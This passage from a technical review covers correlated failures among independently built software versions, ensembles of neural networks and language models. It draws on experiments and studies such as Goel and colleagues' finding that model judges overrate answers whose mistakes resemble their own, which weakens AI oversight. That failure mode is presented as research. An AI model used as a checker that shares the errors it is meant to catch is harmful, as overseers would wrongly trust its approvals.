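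Using different languages made almost no difference to how often two programs failed on identical inputs. In 146 of the 761 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, so a correlation could be calculated. Of those 146 pairs, 81 failed on identical inputs, which is 10.6% of all cross-language pairs, compared with 10.9% of same-language pairs. Bishop had similarly found, in the experiments with human programmers, that strongly structured languages tended to reduce the number of faults but had little effect on how many were shared. This makes sense for a mistake like the circumcircle, since a programmer who has chosen the wrong formula can write it in any language.

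Most of the apparent benefit of mixing agents came from including a better one, as in the earlier comparison of programs in C and Pascal. Programs from different agents failed on identical inputs in 9.6% of pairs, compared with 15.4% for programs from the same agent. But none of the eleven accepted programs from Codex failed, and without them the figures are 17% and 20%.

Ron and colleagues conclude that changing the agent, model and language did not amount to using fundamentally different methodologies. The models may have learned the same shortcut from overlapping training data, though the experiment can't show whether they did. Overlapping training data could also lead them to give the same wrong answers to other questions.

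The experiment also doesn't directly test whether a mixed pair is better than two programs from one method. With only one program from each combination, we can't tell whether a failure reflects a weakness of the method or bad luck on one run. The same agent might use the right circle if asked again. All the results also come from a single specification, and one geometry mistake dominates them. A task without a tempting wrong formula might produce much more varied failures, and newer models might not make this mistake. The experiment does show that methods can differ in several obvious ways and still produce programs with identical failures.

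### Several versions or one good one

Les Hatton argued in *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version* (1997) that extra versions may be worth paying for even when their failures are correlated, and Ron and colleagues regard their results as support for his position. On this view, the choice depends on whether extra versions add more reliability than spending the same money on improving a single version.

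There is some evidence that the gain can be substantial with professional programmers. Littlewood and colleagues cite a 1985 experiment by Anderson and others in which a second version prevented about 70% of the failures that the first would have caused alone. Even if a second version doubles the cost, achieving the same reduction by improving the first might have cost more, because improvement gets steadily more expensive as the remaining faults become rarer and harder to find. The second version may also be cheaper than the first if it only has to perform the most important functions.

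Coding agents make it cheaper to produce extra versions, but also to try several agents and keep the best program. In the launch interceptor experiment, any of the eleven Codex programs would have done better alone than the average three-version vote. More testing would have helped too. A program with only the circumcircle mistake had a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, but less than a 2% chance of passing 10,000.

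That comparison requires a reliable reference program to test against, which developers usually don't have in a real project. They also may not know in advance which agent will do best. Several versions can then be useful during development even if only one goes into service. Wherever the circumcircle programs disagreed with the correct ones, a developer would have had a reason to look for the mistake.

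## Trained models as versions: when disagreement lowers an ensemble's error

Training dozens of neural networks for one task is far cheaper than hiring dozens of programming teams, so machine learning is a good place to test the theory, provided that its terms still apply.

### Training runs as draws from a methodology

Training a network begins with random numbers, which set the initial values of its *weights* (the numbers that training adjusts) and usually the order of the training examples. A computer generates these random numbers from a single number, the *seed*, so training again with a new seed gives a different network even if nothing else changes.

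In Littlewood and Miller's terms, a training procedure is a methodology, and each run with a new seed draws one version from it. The difficulty θ(x) is the share of training runs whose network gets input x wrong. Retraining with new seeds relies on natural diversity. Forced diversity comes from changing the data, the *architecture* (how the network's parts are arranged and connected) or the *objective* (the score that training improves).

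The formulas for joint failure apply unchanged to trained models, and anyone with enough computing power can estimate the difficulty functions in them. If 30 of 100 training runs produce a model that misclassifies a photograph, the photograph's difficulty is about 0.3, and the models from two new runs would both misclassify it with probability about 0.09.

Trained models match the model's versions less closely in other ways. The runs usually share one set of training examples. If those examples count as part of the methodology, the runs are independent draws, and a gap in the data raises θ for the inputs it affects. But if we want to know how the procedure would do with freshly collected data, the shared examples are a common influence of the kind Salako and Strigini studied, and they add to the joint errors. Some methods also train the members of an ensemble together, so the members aren't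 separate draws.

A classifier usually gives a probability for each possible answer, and most ensembles average these probabilities instead of voting. One confident member can then outweigh two hesitant ones, so you can't tell whether the ensemble is wrong by counting the members that are wrong. Classifiers can also fail often, for example on a quarter of the images they are given, so inputs that most versions get wrong, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely, are no longer rare.

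Researchers still use the analogy. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes reliability measures for systems that combine several object detectors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) assigns one difficulty function to a model that writes software and another to the model that checks it.

### New seeds compared with new methods

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, directly compared natural and forced diversity. They collected 82 classifiers for ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and paired ResNet-50, a common network, with others that were increasingly different from it. Some differed only in their seed, others in training settings, architecture, objective or training data.

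For each pair they measured the share of images that exactly one of the two models classified correctly. If the models fail with probabilities pA and pB, this share is

pA + pB − 2 × P(both fail).

The models compared all had similar accuracy, between 74% and 78%, so a larger share meant fewer joint failures. The share grew with each step, from new seeds to new data. ALIGN, which was trained on images paired with text, differed most from ResNet-50. ResNet-50 was right on 76.5% of images and ALIGN on 75.5%, but together they reached 83.4%.

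Some of the models also had opposite strengths, as in Littlewood and Miller's best case. CLIP, another model trained on pictures and text, did better on man-made objects, and ResNet-50 did better on animals and other natural subjects. Changing only the architecture produced no such pattern. The gain from changing the data is hard to interpret because CLIP and ALIGN were trained on large collections that weren't part of ResNet-50's training data, so a pair that includes one of them has more information as well as more diversity.

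Later work suggests that the value of a new seed depends on the kind of network. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) compared networks trained from different starting weights with networks made by blending the weights of trained ones. The blended networks agreed on wrong answers about twice as often, and their ensembles were less accurate. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), separately trained networks for reading handwritten digits disagreed substantially, while networks that shared most of their weights made almost identical predictions. But *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that graph neural networks, which process data about connected objects, ended up very similar even when trained independently.

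### What averaging gains

An ensemble that predicts a number, such as a house price, usually averages its members' predictions. In 1994, Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed exactly how much this helps. Let y be the true value, vᵢ the prediction of member i, and v̄ the average prediction. Each member's error has two parts:

vᵢ − y = (vᵢ − v̄) + (v̄ − y).

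Squaring both sides gives

(vᵢ − y)² = (vᵢ − v̄)² + 2(vᵢ − v̄)(v̄ − y) + (v̄ − y)².

Now average over the members. The middle term disappears, because the members' departures from their own average add up to zero. Rearranging what is left gives

(v̄ − y)² = average of (vᵢ − y)² − average of (vᵢ − v̄)².

The ensemble's squared error is therefore the average squared error of its members minus their spread. The spread can't be negative, so the ensemble's squared error is never higher than its members' average, although it can be higher than the best member's.

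Suppose the true value is 10 and the ensemble has two members:

| Predictions | Average member error | Spread | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 13 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 9 and 13 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 and 14 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 11 and 17 | 25 | 9 | 16 |

Suppose the true value is 10 and an ensemble averages two members' predictions, 11 and 13. Changing 11 to 9 leaves that member just as accurate but puts it on the other side of the truth, so the ensemble's squared error falls by the full increase in spread (the variance of the predictions). Moving the original predictions apart to 10 and 14 leaves the ensemble's error unchanged, because the members' average error rises by as much as the spread. Predictions of 11 and 17 have nine times the original spread, but the ensemble's error is four times as large.

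Krogh and Vedelsby wrote "We want the networks to disagree!", provided the individual errors didn't increase. They tried to achieve this by withholding different training examples from each of five small networks. With 40 of the 200 examples withheld from each network, the ensemble did no better than with none withheld. In other versions of the experiment, it sometimes did better and sometimes worse.

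The true value y doesn't appear in the formula for spread, so researchers can measure spread on unlabelled inputs. Spread also can't exceed the average member error, since the ensemble's squared error can't be negative. A large spread on an input therefore means that at least some members are badly wrong, though members that agree may all be wrong in the same way. Krogh and Vedelsby used spread to choose which examples to label. Repeatedly choosing the input with the largest spread out of 800 candidates gave a more accurate ensemble than choosing at random.

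*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) extends the identity to other measures of error, and its results show the limits of reseeding. Suppose that networks from procedure A predict 12 on average, when the truth is 10. Averaging more of them gives a steadier prediction, but it settles at 12. The remaining error is the procedure's *bias*. If networks from procedure B predict 9 on average, an equal mixture of the two settles at 10.5, which is better than either alone. But if B's networks predict 13 on average, the mixture settles at 12.5, which is worse than A alone. As with programs, a second method helps most when it errs in the opposite direction from the first.

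### Helpful and harmful disagreement

Voting doesn't have the same guarantee. Wood and colleagues proved that when answers are either right or wrong, the gap between an ensemble's error and its members' average error depends on the correct answers, whatever rule combines the members. They relate this to Gavin Brown and Ludmila Kuncheva's earlier division of disagreement into "good" and "bad".

The division is easy to derive for yes-or-no questions. Let d be the share of members that disagree with the majority on a question. If the majority is right, the dissenters are the members that are wrong, so the average member error is d and the vote's error is 0, or d − d. If the majority is wrong, only the dissenters are right, so the average member error is 1 − d and the vote's error is 1, or (1 − d) + d. Averaging over all the questions gives

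vote error = average member error − helpful disagreement + harmful disagreement.

For example, suppose three models answer four questions and make four mistakes between them. Their average error is then 4/12 however the mistakes fall:

| Models wrong on questions 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Helpful disagreement | Harmful disagreement | Vote error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4/12 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 1, 0 | 2/12 | 1/12 | 3/12 |
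| 3, 1, 0, 0 | 1/12 | 0 | 3/12 |
| 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0 | 2/12 | 6/12 |

The models in the bottom row disagree on two questions and those in the row above on only one, but the bottom row's vote is wrong twice as often. When two models are wrong, a correct answer from the third can't change the result of the vote. Only the models in the third row are ever all wrong on the same question, so only they would fail as a 1-out-of-3 system.

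Without labels, a researcher can count the disagreements between models but can't tell which ones help. Alves, Almeida and Pimentel (2026) faced this problem in *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches*, which combines programs that look for unknown phenomena in particle collisions. Their ensembles usually did somewhat worse than the best single program but were more consistent across different kinds of signal, which is useful when nobody knows what signal to expect.

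### Training networks to spread out

If spread lowers an ensemble's error, an obvious idea is to reward it during training. Liu and Yao did this in 1999 with *negative correlation learning*, which trains all the members together. For predictions of numbers, training minimises

average member error − λ × spread,

where λ sets the size of the reward. With λ at 0, the members might as well be trained separately. With λ at 1, the identity makes the whole expression equal to the ensemble's own squared error. The reward favours members whose errors offset one another, such as predictions of 9 and 13 when the truth is 10. Salako and Strigini's manager, who watches two teams and keeps steering one away from the other, is doing much the same thing.

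However, when λ is 1, the objective doesn't require any member to be accurate. Predictions of −90 and 110 score as well as two predictions of 10, because both pairs average 10. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) found that networks trained together to minimize the ensemble's error generally do worse than networks trained separately. Members that have learned much the same thing can inflate their measured diversity by shifting their predictions in opposite directions. These shifts cancel out in the average during training but may not on new inputs.

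### Why pushing classifiers apart can reduce accuracy

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested rewards for spread by training 574 ensembles of image classifiers, mostly with four members each, using four datasets, six main architectures and four measures of spread. They also reversed the sign of the reward, which penalized spread and trained members to be more alike.

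| | Small networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding spread | 73% of 86 ensembles improved | 61% of 134 ensembles got worse |
| Penalising spread | 56% of 82 ensembles got worse | 74% of 149 ensembles did as well or better |

Another 29% of the large-network ensembles trained for spread showed no significant change. On ImageNet, an ordinary ensemble of three networks was right 71.5% of the time. A moderate reward for spread lowered this to 71.1%, and a strong one to 70.2%.

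Abe and colleagues' explanation is that large classifiers are already right, and confident, about most inputs. Suppose two members both give the correct answer a probability of 0.98. Neither probability can exceed 1, so the two can differ widely only if one member becomes much less sure. If one falls to 0.60, the average can be at most 0.80. Predictions of house prices have no such ceiling, so one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Consistent with this explanation, large networks trained to predict numbers could benefit from a reward for spread.

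They also looked at the test images on which the reward had increased spread the most. An ordinary ensemble would have classified most of them correctly. This was true of small networks as well, but small networks make more wrong or hesitant predictions, which have less to lose. To push members apart only where they would otherwise be wrong, the training method would have to know in advance where that was. (DivDis and D-BAT reward disagreement on a separate unlabelled set instead, which avoids a direct conflict with the labelled examples.)

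Using different architectures also avoids the conflict, since each network can train separately for accuracy. Abe and colleagues built 1,477 mixed ensembles, each from four existing networks of similar quality. At the same average quality, mixed ensembles generally did better than ensembles of one architecture, as Littlewood and Miller's theory would suggest. But the best ensembles contained the best networks, which made nearly identical predictions. Abe and colleagues concluded that improving an ensemble's members helps more than making them different.

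That advice depends on which models are available. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues combined a network that was 80.9% accurate with ALIGN, which was 75.5% accurate, and the ensemble reached 84.9%. The weaker model helped because it had learned from different data in a different way. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) cites newer evidence that improving individual members helps more than adding members, but also evidence that several small networks can beat one large network on unfamiliar kinds of data. It describes the general problem of encouraging diversity as still open.

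### Tests on damaged images

In a 2023 study, Rosales and colleagues tested whether diversity protects classifiers from damaged images, but they did not estimate the Littlewood–Miller model's difficulty functions. They used ordinary ImageNet photographs, a newer set of similar photographs, and four sets damaged by lines, water drops, checkerboards or cloudy patterns. None of the networks had been trained on images damaged in these ways.

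Networks with similar accuracy on clean images could differ greatly on damaged ones. Lines reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.9% to 35.0%, but EfficientNet's only from 74.8% to 51.1%, so choosing between the two by clean accuracy would have meant picking the one that handled lines much worse. Architecture seemed to matter more than size or clean accuracy.

They trained 14 models and tested all 364 possible ensembles of three. When the members voted, the vast majority of ensembles did worse than their best member. Averaging the members' scores worked better. Ensembles whose members disagreed more gained less over their best member. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues had seemed to find the opposite, even though both studies measured disagreement by counting the inputs on which exactly one of two models was right.

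The two results are compatible. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy, so extra disagreement meant fewer joint failures. Rosales and colleagues combined models of unequal quality, and a good model disagrees with a poor one largely because the poor one makes more mistakes. They also compared the ensemble with its best member rather than its average member, which makes adding a weak model look worse.

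They therefore tried a different measure, based on which pixels had most influenced each model's answer. Two models can both be right while relying on different parts of a picture, so this kind of diversity doesn't require errors. It correlated only weakly with larger gains. On damaged images, the members' average accuracy predicted the gain better than either measure of diversity.

They also trained groups of three ResNet-50s with negative correlation learning. Rewarding spread directly didn't make the groups more resistant to damage, and on ImageNet the networks failed to learn when λ was above 0.2. A related method, which minimised a weighted mix of the ensemble's error and the members' average error, did significantly better on three of the four kinds of damage. For squared error, the Krogh–Vedelsby identity makes this the same as rewarding spread, but for classifiers the two methods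 differ. Rewarding differences in the influential pixels made training unstable, and the group reached only 63.7% accuracy on clean images.

Three separately trained networks with different architectures gave more varied predictions on all six test sets than three ResNet-50s trained with a reward for diversity. The mixed group was also more accurate on clean images, at 78.2% compared with 76.1%. But varying the architecture didn't always help much. Among 11 networks of different widths and depths that were extracted from one larger network and shared its weights, none of the 165 possible groups of three gained as much as 0.04% in accuracy.

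## Shared errors among separately built language models

Language models come from competing companies that keep much of their data and training methods secret, so their mistakes might be more varied than those of image classifiers trained on the same photographs. For this reason, people who use one model to check another's answers often choose models from different companies.

To test this with the Littlewood–Miller model, one can treat each company as a methodology and each of its models as a version. If the companies' methodologies differ in ways that affect failures, two models from different companies should fail together less often than two equally accurate models from the same company.

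### Measuring shared errors

*Joint failure* here is the share of questions that both models get wrong. *Error agreement* is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Error agreement matters for voting because two wrong models outvote a correct one only if their wrong answers match. It also matters for checking because a checker that makes the same mistake as the model it checks will approve the wrong answer.

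The simplest measure is the share of all questions on which two models give the same answer, but it can be very misleading. Suppose two pairs of models each answer 1,000 questions with four options:

| | Accurate pair | Weaker pair |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 90% | 60% |
| Both right | 810 | 500 |
| Only one right | 180 | 200 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 3 | 200 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 7 | 100 |
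| Raw agreement | 81.3% | 70.0% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 81.3% | 41.3% |
| Chance-corrected agreement | 0 | 0.49 |

The accurate models agree more often, but only because both are usually right. Their mistakes overlap no more than independent mistakes would. The weaker models both fail on 300 questions, compared with the 160 expected if they failed independently, and they give the same wrong answer on two-thirds of those 300.

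Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for accuracy and chance. If two independent models have accuracies a₁ and a₂, they give the same answer to a four-option question with probability

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/3.

The first term covers matching right answers. The second covers matching wrong ones, since two models choosing at random among three wrong options match a third of the time. The corrected score is

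(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The measure is 0 for independent models, 1 for models that always agree, and negative for models that agree less often than independent ones. The full version, called CAPA, uses the probability each model assigns to every option, not just its chosen answer.

### More accurate models make more similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% of the time on the Helm questions. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 12.7% and 33% of the time. In a third test, 20 models rated how well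 CVs fitted job descriptions, and their ratings tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction.

Random choice is a poor baseline, though, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. If 70% of the models that get a question wrong choose one option, 20% another and 10% the third, two models that err independently will still choose the same wrong option 54% of the time. Much of the 60% agreement on Helm could therefore come from the questions.

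The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched. On Helm, the regression by Kim and colleagues implies that when two models both get a question wrong, they give the same answer about 13 percentage points more often if both are one standard deviation above average accuracy than if both are average. On the Hugging Face questions, the difference is about 5 points. Kim and colleagues suggest that more accurate models may tend to give the wrong answers that are closest to being right.

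Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models using their corrected score. They grouped the models by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups. Models were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so difficulty didn't seem to explain the trend. Perhaps training removes the mistakes unique to one model sooner than those common to all, much as testing seemed to do with flight control programs. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's models are far more accurate.

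### How much the developer matters

Two more recent studies also compared pairs from the same developer with pairs from different ones. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, did so for 15 models from nine developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used 15 models from five families and asked them whether claims were true. The figures for Kim and colleagues are what their regression implies for models of average accuracy:

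| Study | Measure | Same developer or family | Different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Helm | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 62% | 60% |
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 46% | 40% |
| Chen, mixed questions | Correlation between errors | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | Correlation between errors | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Correlation between errors | 0.36 | 0.26 |

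Choosing a different developer helped every time, but not by much. By this test, the companies' methodologies produce models that differ only slightly in where they fail.

Even the drop from 0.36 to 0.26 prevents few joint errors. If two models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the covariance formula becomes

P(both accept a false claim) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

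Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both models would accept the same 4% of false claims. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises this share to 9.8%, and a correlation of 0.26 raises it to 8.2%. Cutting each model's error rate from 20% to 17.3% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would also lower the share from 9.8% to about 8.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues found even less improvement. Both models in a pair accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time when they came from different families, compared with 9.8% when they came from the same family. These figures come from simple classifiers trained to predict whether a claim is true from a model's internal activity, not from the models' written answers. With a second type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs (8.9% compared with 8.4%), partly because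 two families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average.

After written answers were adjusted for many models' tendency to answer "yes" too often, two models both accepted 13.3% of false claims. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been 9.3%, so correlation added 4.0 percentage points. A more accurate second model may therefore prevent more shared errors than a more different one.

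### When one model judges another

Suppose a model judges another by checking whether their answers match. The score it gives is then the raw agreement between them. Each of the weaker models in the earlier example would score the other at 70%, ten points too high. Each of the accurate models would score the other at 81.3%, almost nine points too low. In general,

judge's score − true accuracy = P(both give the same wrong answer) − P(only the judge is wrong).

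Kim and colleagues found this pattern on the leaderboards, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and underrated more accurate ones. These errors make the difference in accuracy between a judge and the models it rates look smaller than it is.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was right more often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%). Excluding the judge from the models it ranks is therefore not enough to remove the bias.

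Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to catch some shared errors without an answer key. For example, a tester asks two models whether 61 is less than 72 and, separately, whether it is greater. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, the tester can't distinguish this from agreement on the truth. On three of their datasets, typically between 8% and 37% of the claims both models accepted were false, but this check could prove an error in only 2% to 11%.

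### Choosing models by how they write

If the developer's name is a poor guide, measuring how much the models differ may be better. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a measure that needs no answer key. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then compared the responses using file compression.

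A compression program shortens text by exploiting predictable patterns. If two responses take up less space compressed together than separately, they share patterns, but perhaps only because they use the same characters in similar proportions. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the contents of each response, repeated the comparison, and removed whatever similarity could be predicted from the shuffled versions. The remaining similarity reflects how the two models arrange their text. Despite its name, "inferred generative-process diversity" measures only the text and doesn't show how the models work internally.

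They then checked whether models that wrote differently also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. They corrected for chance using how often the other models' wrong answers to each question matched, so two models choosing the same tempting wrong option didn't count as evidence that they were alike.

Pairs of models that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers. After allowing for accuracy and for differences in meaning, the average correlation between difference in writing and shared wrong answers was −0.216. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but it accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation between pairs. Measuring meaning with stronger software weakened it to −0.128 and −0.106.

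They also ranked all of the roughly 502,000 possible groups of five models by this measure, and compared the 200 most diverse with groups of similar accuracy. Under majority vote, the diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for the others. They gave only slightly more correct answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6, because in some cases a wrong majority was replaced by no majority. When at least four models had to agree, the diverse groups answered fewer questions and were no more reliable on those they answered.

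Responses to unrelated prompts can predict shared failures, which is encouraging. But the gain is small, and the comparison was with other groups of five, not with the best single model.

### The limit on combining models

Measures of pairs can't show how often a whole group fails. Suppose models A, B and C answer four yes-or-no questions, and compare two possible patterns of errors:

| Models that are wrong | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
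|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pattern | A, B and C | A | B | C |
| Second pattern | None | A and B | A and C | B and C |

Under both patterns, each model is wrong on half the questions and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, the rate expected if their errors were independent. Under the first pattern, every model is wrong on question 1, so no method of choosing between their answers can get it right. Under the second, at least one model is right on every question, but a majority vote is wrong on three questions, compared with one under the first.

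Chen therefore recommends measuring how often every model in a group is wrong, because no vote or other method that selects one of their answers can be right on those questions. In a test of 67 models from 21 developers on 330 mathematics problems, all the models failed on the same 17, or 5.2%, so a perfect method of choosing among their answers would have been right 94.8% of the time. The best single model was right 83.6% of the time. Based on pairwise correlations, all the models would have been expected to fail together on only about 2.3% of problems.

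*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) uses correlations between models' errors to calculate how much adding models can help. If errors are independent, the best group consists of the most accurate models. If errors are correlated, the group's error rate can't fall below a certain level, however many models it contains. For models that are right 80% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5 between the hidden variables that determine their errors, that level is about 12%. Chen's results suggest that such formulas can underestimate how often a large group fails together.

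Question format also affects how often models fail together. Chen found no multiple-choice science question that all 52 models tested got wrong. When models had to answer 79 of these questions without seeing the options, there were ten that every model got wrong. Lucky guesses probably explain much of the difference. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, the chance of all of them being wrong would be less than one in a million. However, a correct guess doesn't help someone who can't tell which answer is correct.

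Even when at least one model is right, it is hard to tell which. Chen tried four ways of choosing among 15 models based on the question, and none achieved more than 9% of the possible improvement. Voting among three of those models did worse on average than the best of the three alone, by 2 percentage points on easier questions and 10 on harder ones.

Diversity helped when the models were similarly accurate. Votes among three different models beat votes among three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points. This is the most direct comparison of forced and natural diversity in these studies, and forced diversity did better. On the mathematics problems, the gain was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

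A vote among models can be much less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. A vote among all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer.

The vote gave every model equal weight, including one that was right only 57.7% of the time. But weak models alone can't explain the result, because if all 15 had failed independently at their actual rates, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time. Instead, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote still did better than 11 of the 15 models, so it would have been a reasonable choice for someone who didn't know which was best.

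### Why the errors coincide

The Eckhardt–Lee model shows that hard questions are enough to make errors coincide. For *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 models to estimate unfamiliar quantities, collecting about 350 answers from each model to each of 529 questions. On any one question, a model's repeated answers varied almost independently around their average, much as the Eckhardt–Lee model assumes. That average was often far from the truth, so combining 30 answers from one model typically reduced its error by only 1.7%. Combining 30 independent answers centred on the truth would have reduced it by at least 74%.

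Different models also tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. All of them overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but even with this trend removed, the correlations between their errors were 0.60 to 0.69. Mixing answers from five similarly accurate models reduced the error by 6.6% compared with using several answers from each model alone, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

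Wrong answer keys can create the appearance of shared mistakes, because every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their questions as possibly having wrong answers in the key. Removing those questions changed the models' average errors by only about 5%, so wrong keys weren't the main cause of the shared mistakes. They could matter more for Chen's limit on the mathematics problems, which depends on only 17 questions. Grading software can also make mistakes. Chen had to replace a program that misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points.

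Some questions are impossible to answer from the information provided. Among the ten hardest questions in the Colombian test, two depended on a document that the models hadn't received, and one concerned a court ruling issued after they were trained. Another included the answer option "thirty percent (10%)". Using models from more developers would not have helped with any of these.

None of these studies isolates the effect of training on the same text. To do so, researchers would need to train otherwise similar models on deliberately different text and compare their failures. Commercial models differ in too many other ways, and their developers rarely disclose their training data.

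Evidence about the effect of shared ancestry is mixed. Fortuna and Bertalanič couldn't show that models from the same family had more similar errors than others. Manrique and colleagues found that models grouped together by ability more than by developer, but they measured similarity by raw agreement, which is high for any two accurate models.

The connection can be much clearer in individual pairs of models. Kim and colleagues report that two Llama models, one apparently built on a close relative of the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. The figure was 99.87% for Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3. They know of no public statement linking these two models, but such a close match would be surprising without a common origin. A customer who bought both for diversity would get very little of it.

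## DivDis: training several solutions to give independent predictions

Someone who trains a model can look for a second solution to the same task, whereas a customer who buys two language models can't make them differ. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposed a method called DivDis, which trains several classifiers to fit the same labelled images while pushing their predictions on other, unlabelled images towards independence. The user then uses a few extra labels to choose which classifier to keep.

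### Labels that fit more than one rule

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical network learning to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training photographs stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the network can do well by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then mislabels a cow at the beach. The background is a *spurious feature*, one that predicts the label in the training data but not where people will use the model.

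Suppose that every cow in the training data stands on grass and every camel on sand. A rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background then both fit the labels perfectly, so the labels don't show which rule is intended. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use the term *underspecification* for cases like this, in which a training procedure could return many solutions that do equally well on new data from the same source. They found that such solutions can behave very differently in use, even when only the random seed differed in training.

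A model can rely on a spurious feature for reasons other than underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks may reflect information that the doctor had and the photograph doesn't show. If so, a classifier that ignores the ink fits the training data less well than one that uses it. DivDis doesn't help in that case, because it looks only for solutions that fit the labels about equally well.

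### Why new seeds often find the same rule

Even if the animal and the background fit the labels equally well, retraining with new seeds may not produce a network that uses the animal. Ordinary training has a *simplicity bias*, meaning it tends to settle on the simplest feature that predicts the labels.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, demonstrated an extreme form of this bias. They made images that each combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. Every image in one class paired a 0 with a car, and every image in the other paired a 1 with a truck. Four types of network learned to classify these images perfectly using only the digit. Shuffling the photographs between images had no effect on their answers, but shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. A network trained on the photographs alone was right 95.4% of the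 time, so the photographs weren't too hard to learn from.

Ensembles didn't solve the problem. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues combined one easy feature, which could give the right answer only 75% of the time, with several harder features that were always right. Every network used the easy feature and made the same mistakes, so ensembles of three, five and ten networks were 75% accurate, just like a single network. When all the features were equally complex, networks with different seeds relied on different features, and ensembles of five improved accuracy by about 15% and ensembles of ten by about 20%.

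This may explain why changing the seed matters a lot in some of the cases that D'Amour and colleagues studied and little in others. New seeds can produce useful natural diversity when several features are about equally easy to learn, but when one is much easier, nearly every run learns it. If that feature is the background, a cow on sand has a difficulty close to 1 in the Eckhardt–Lee model, so a second network trained the same way will almost certainly get it wrong too.

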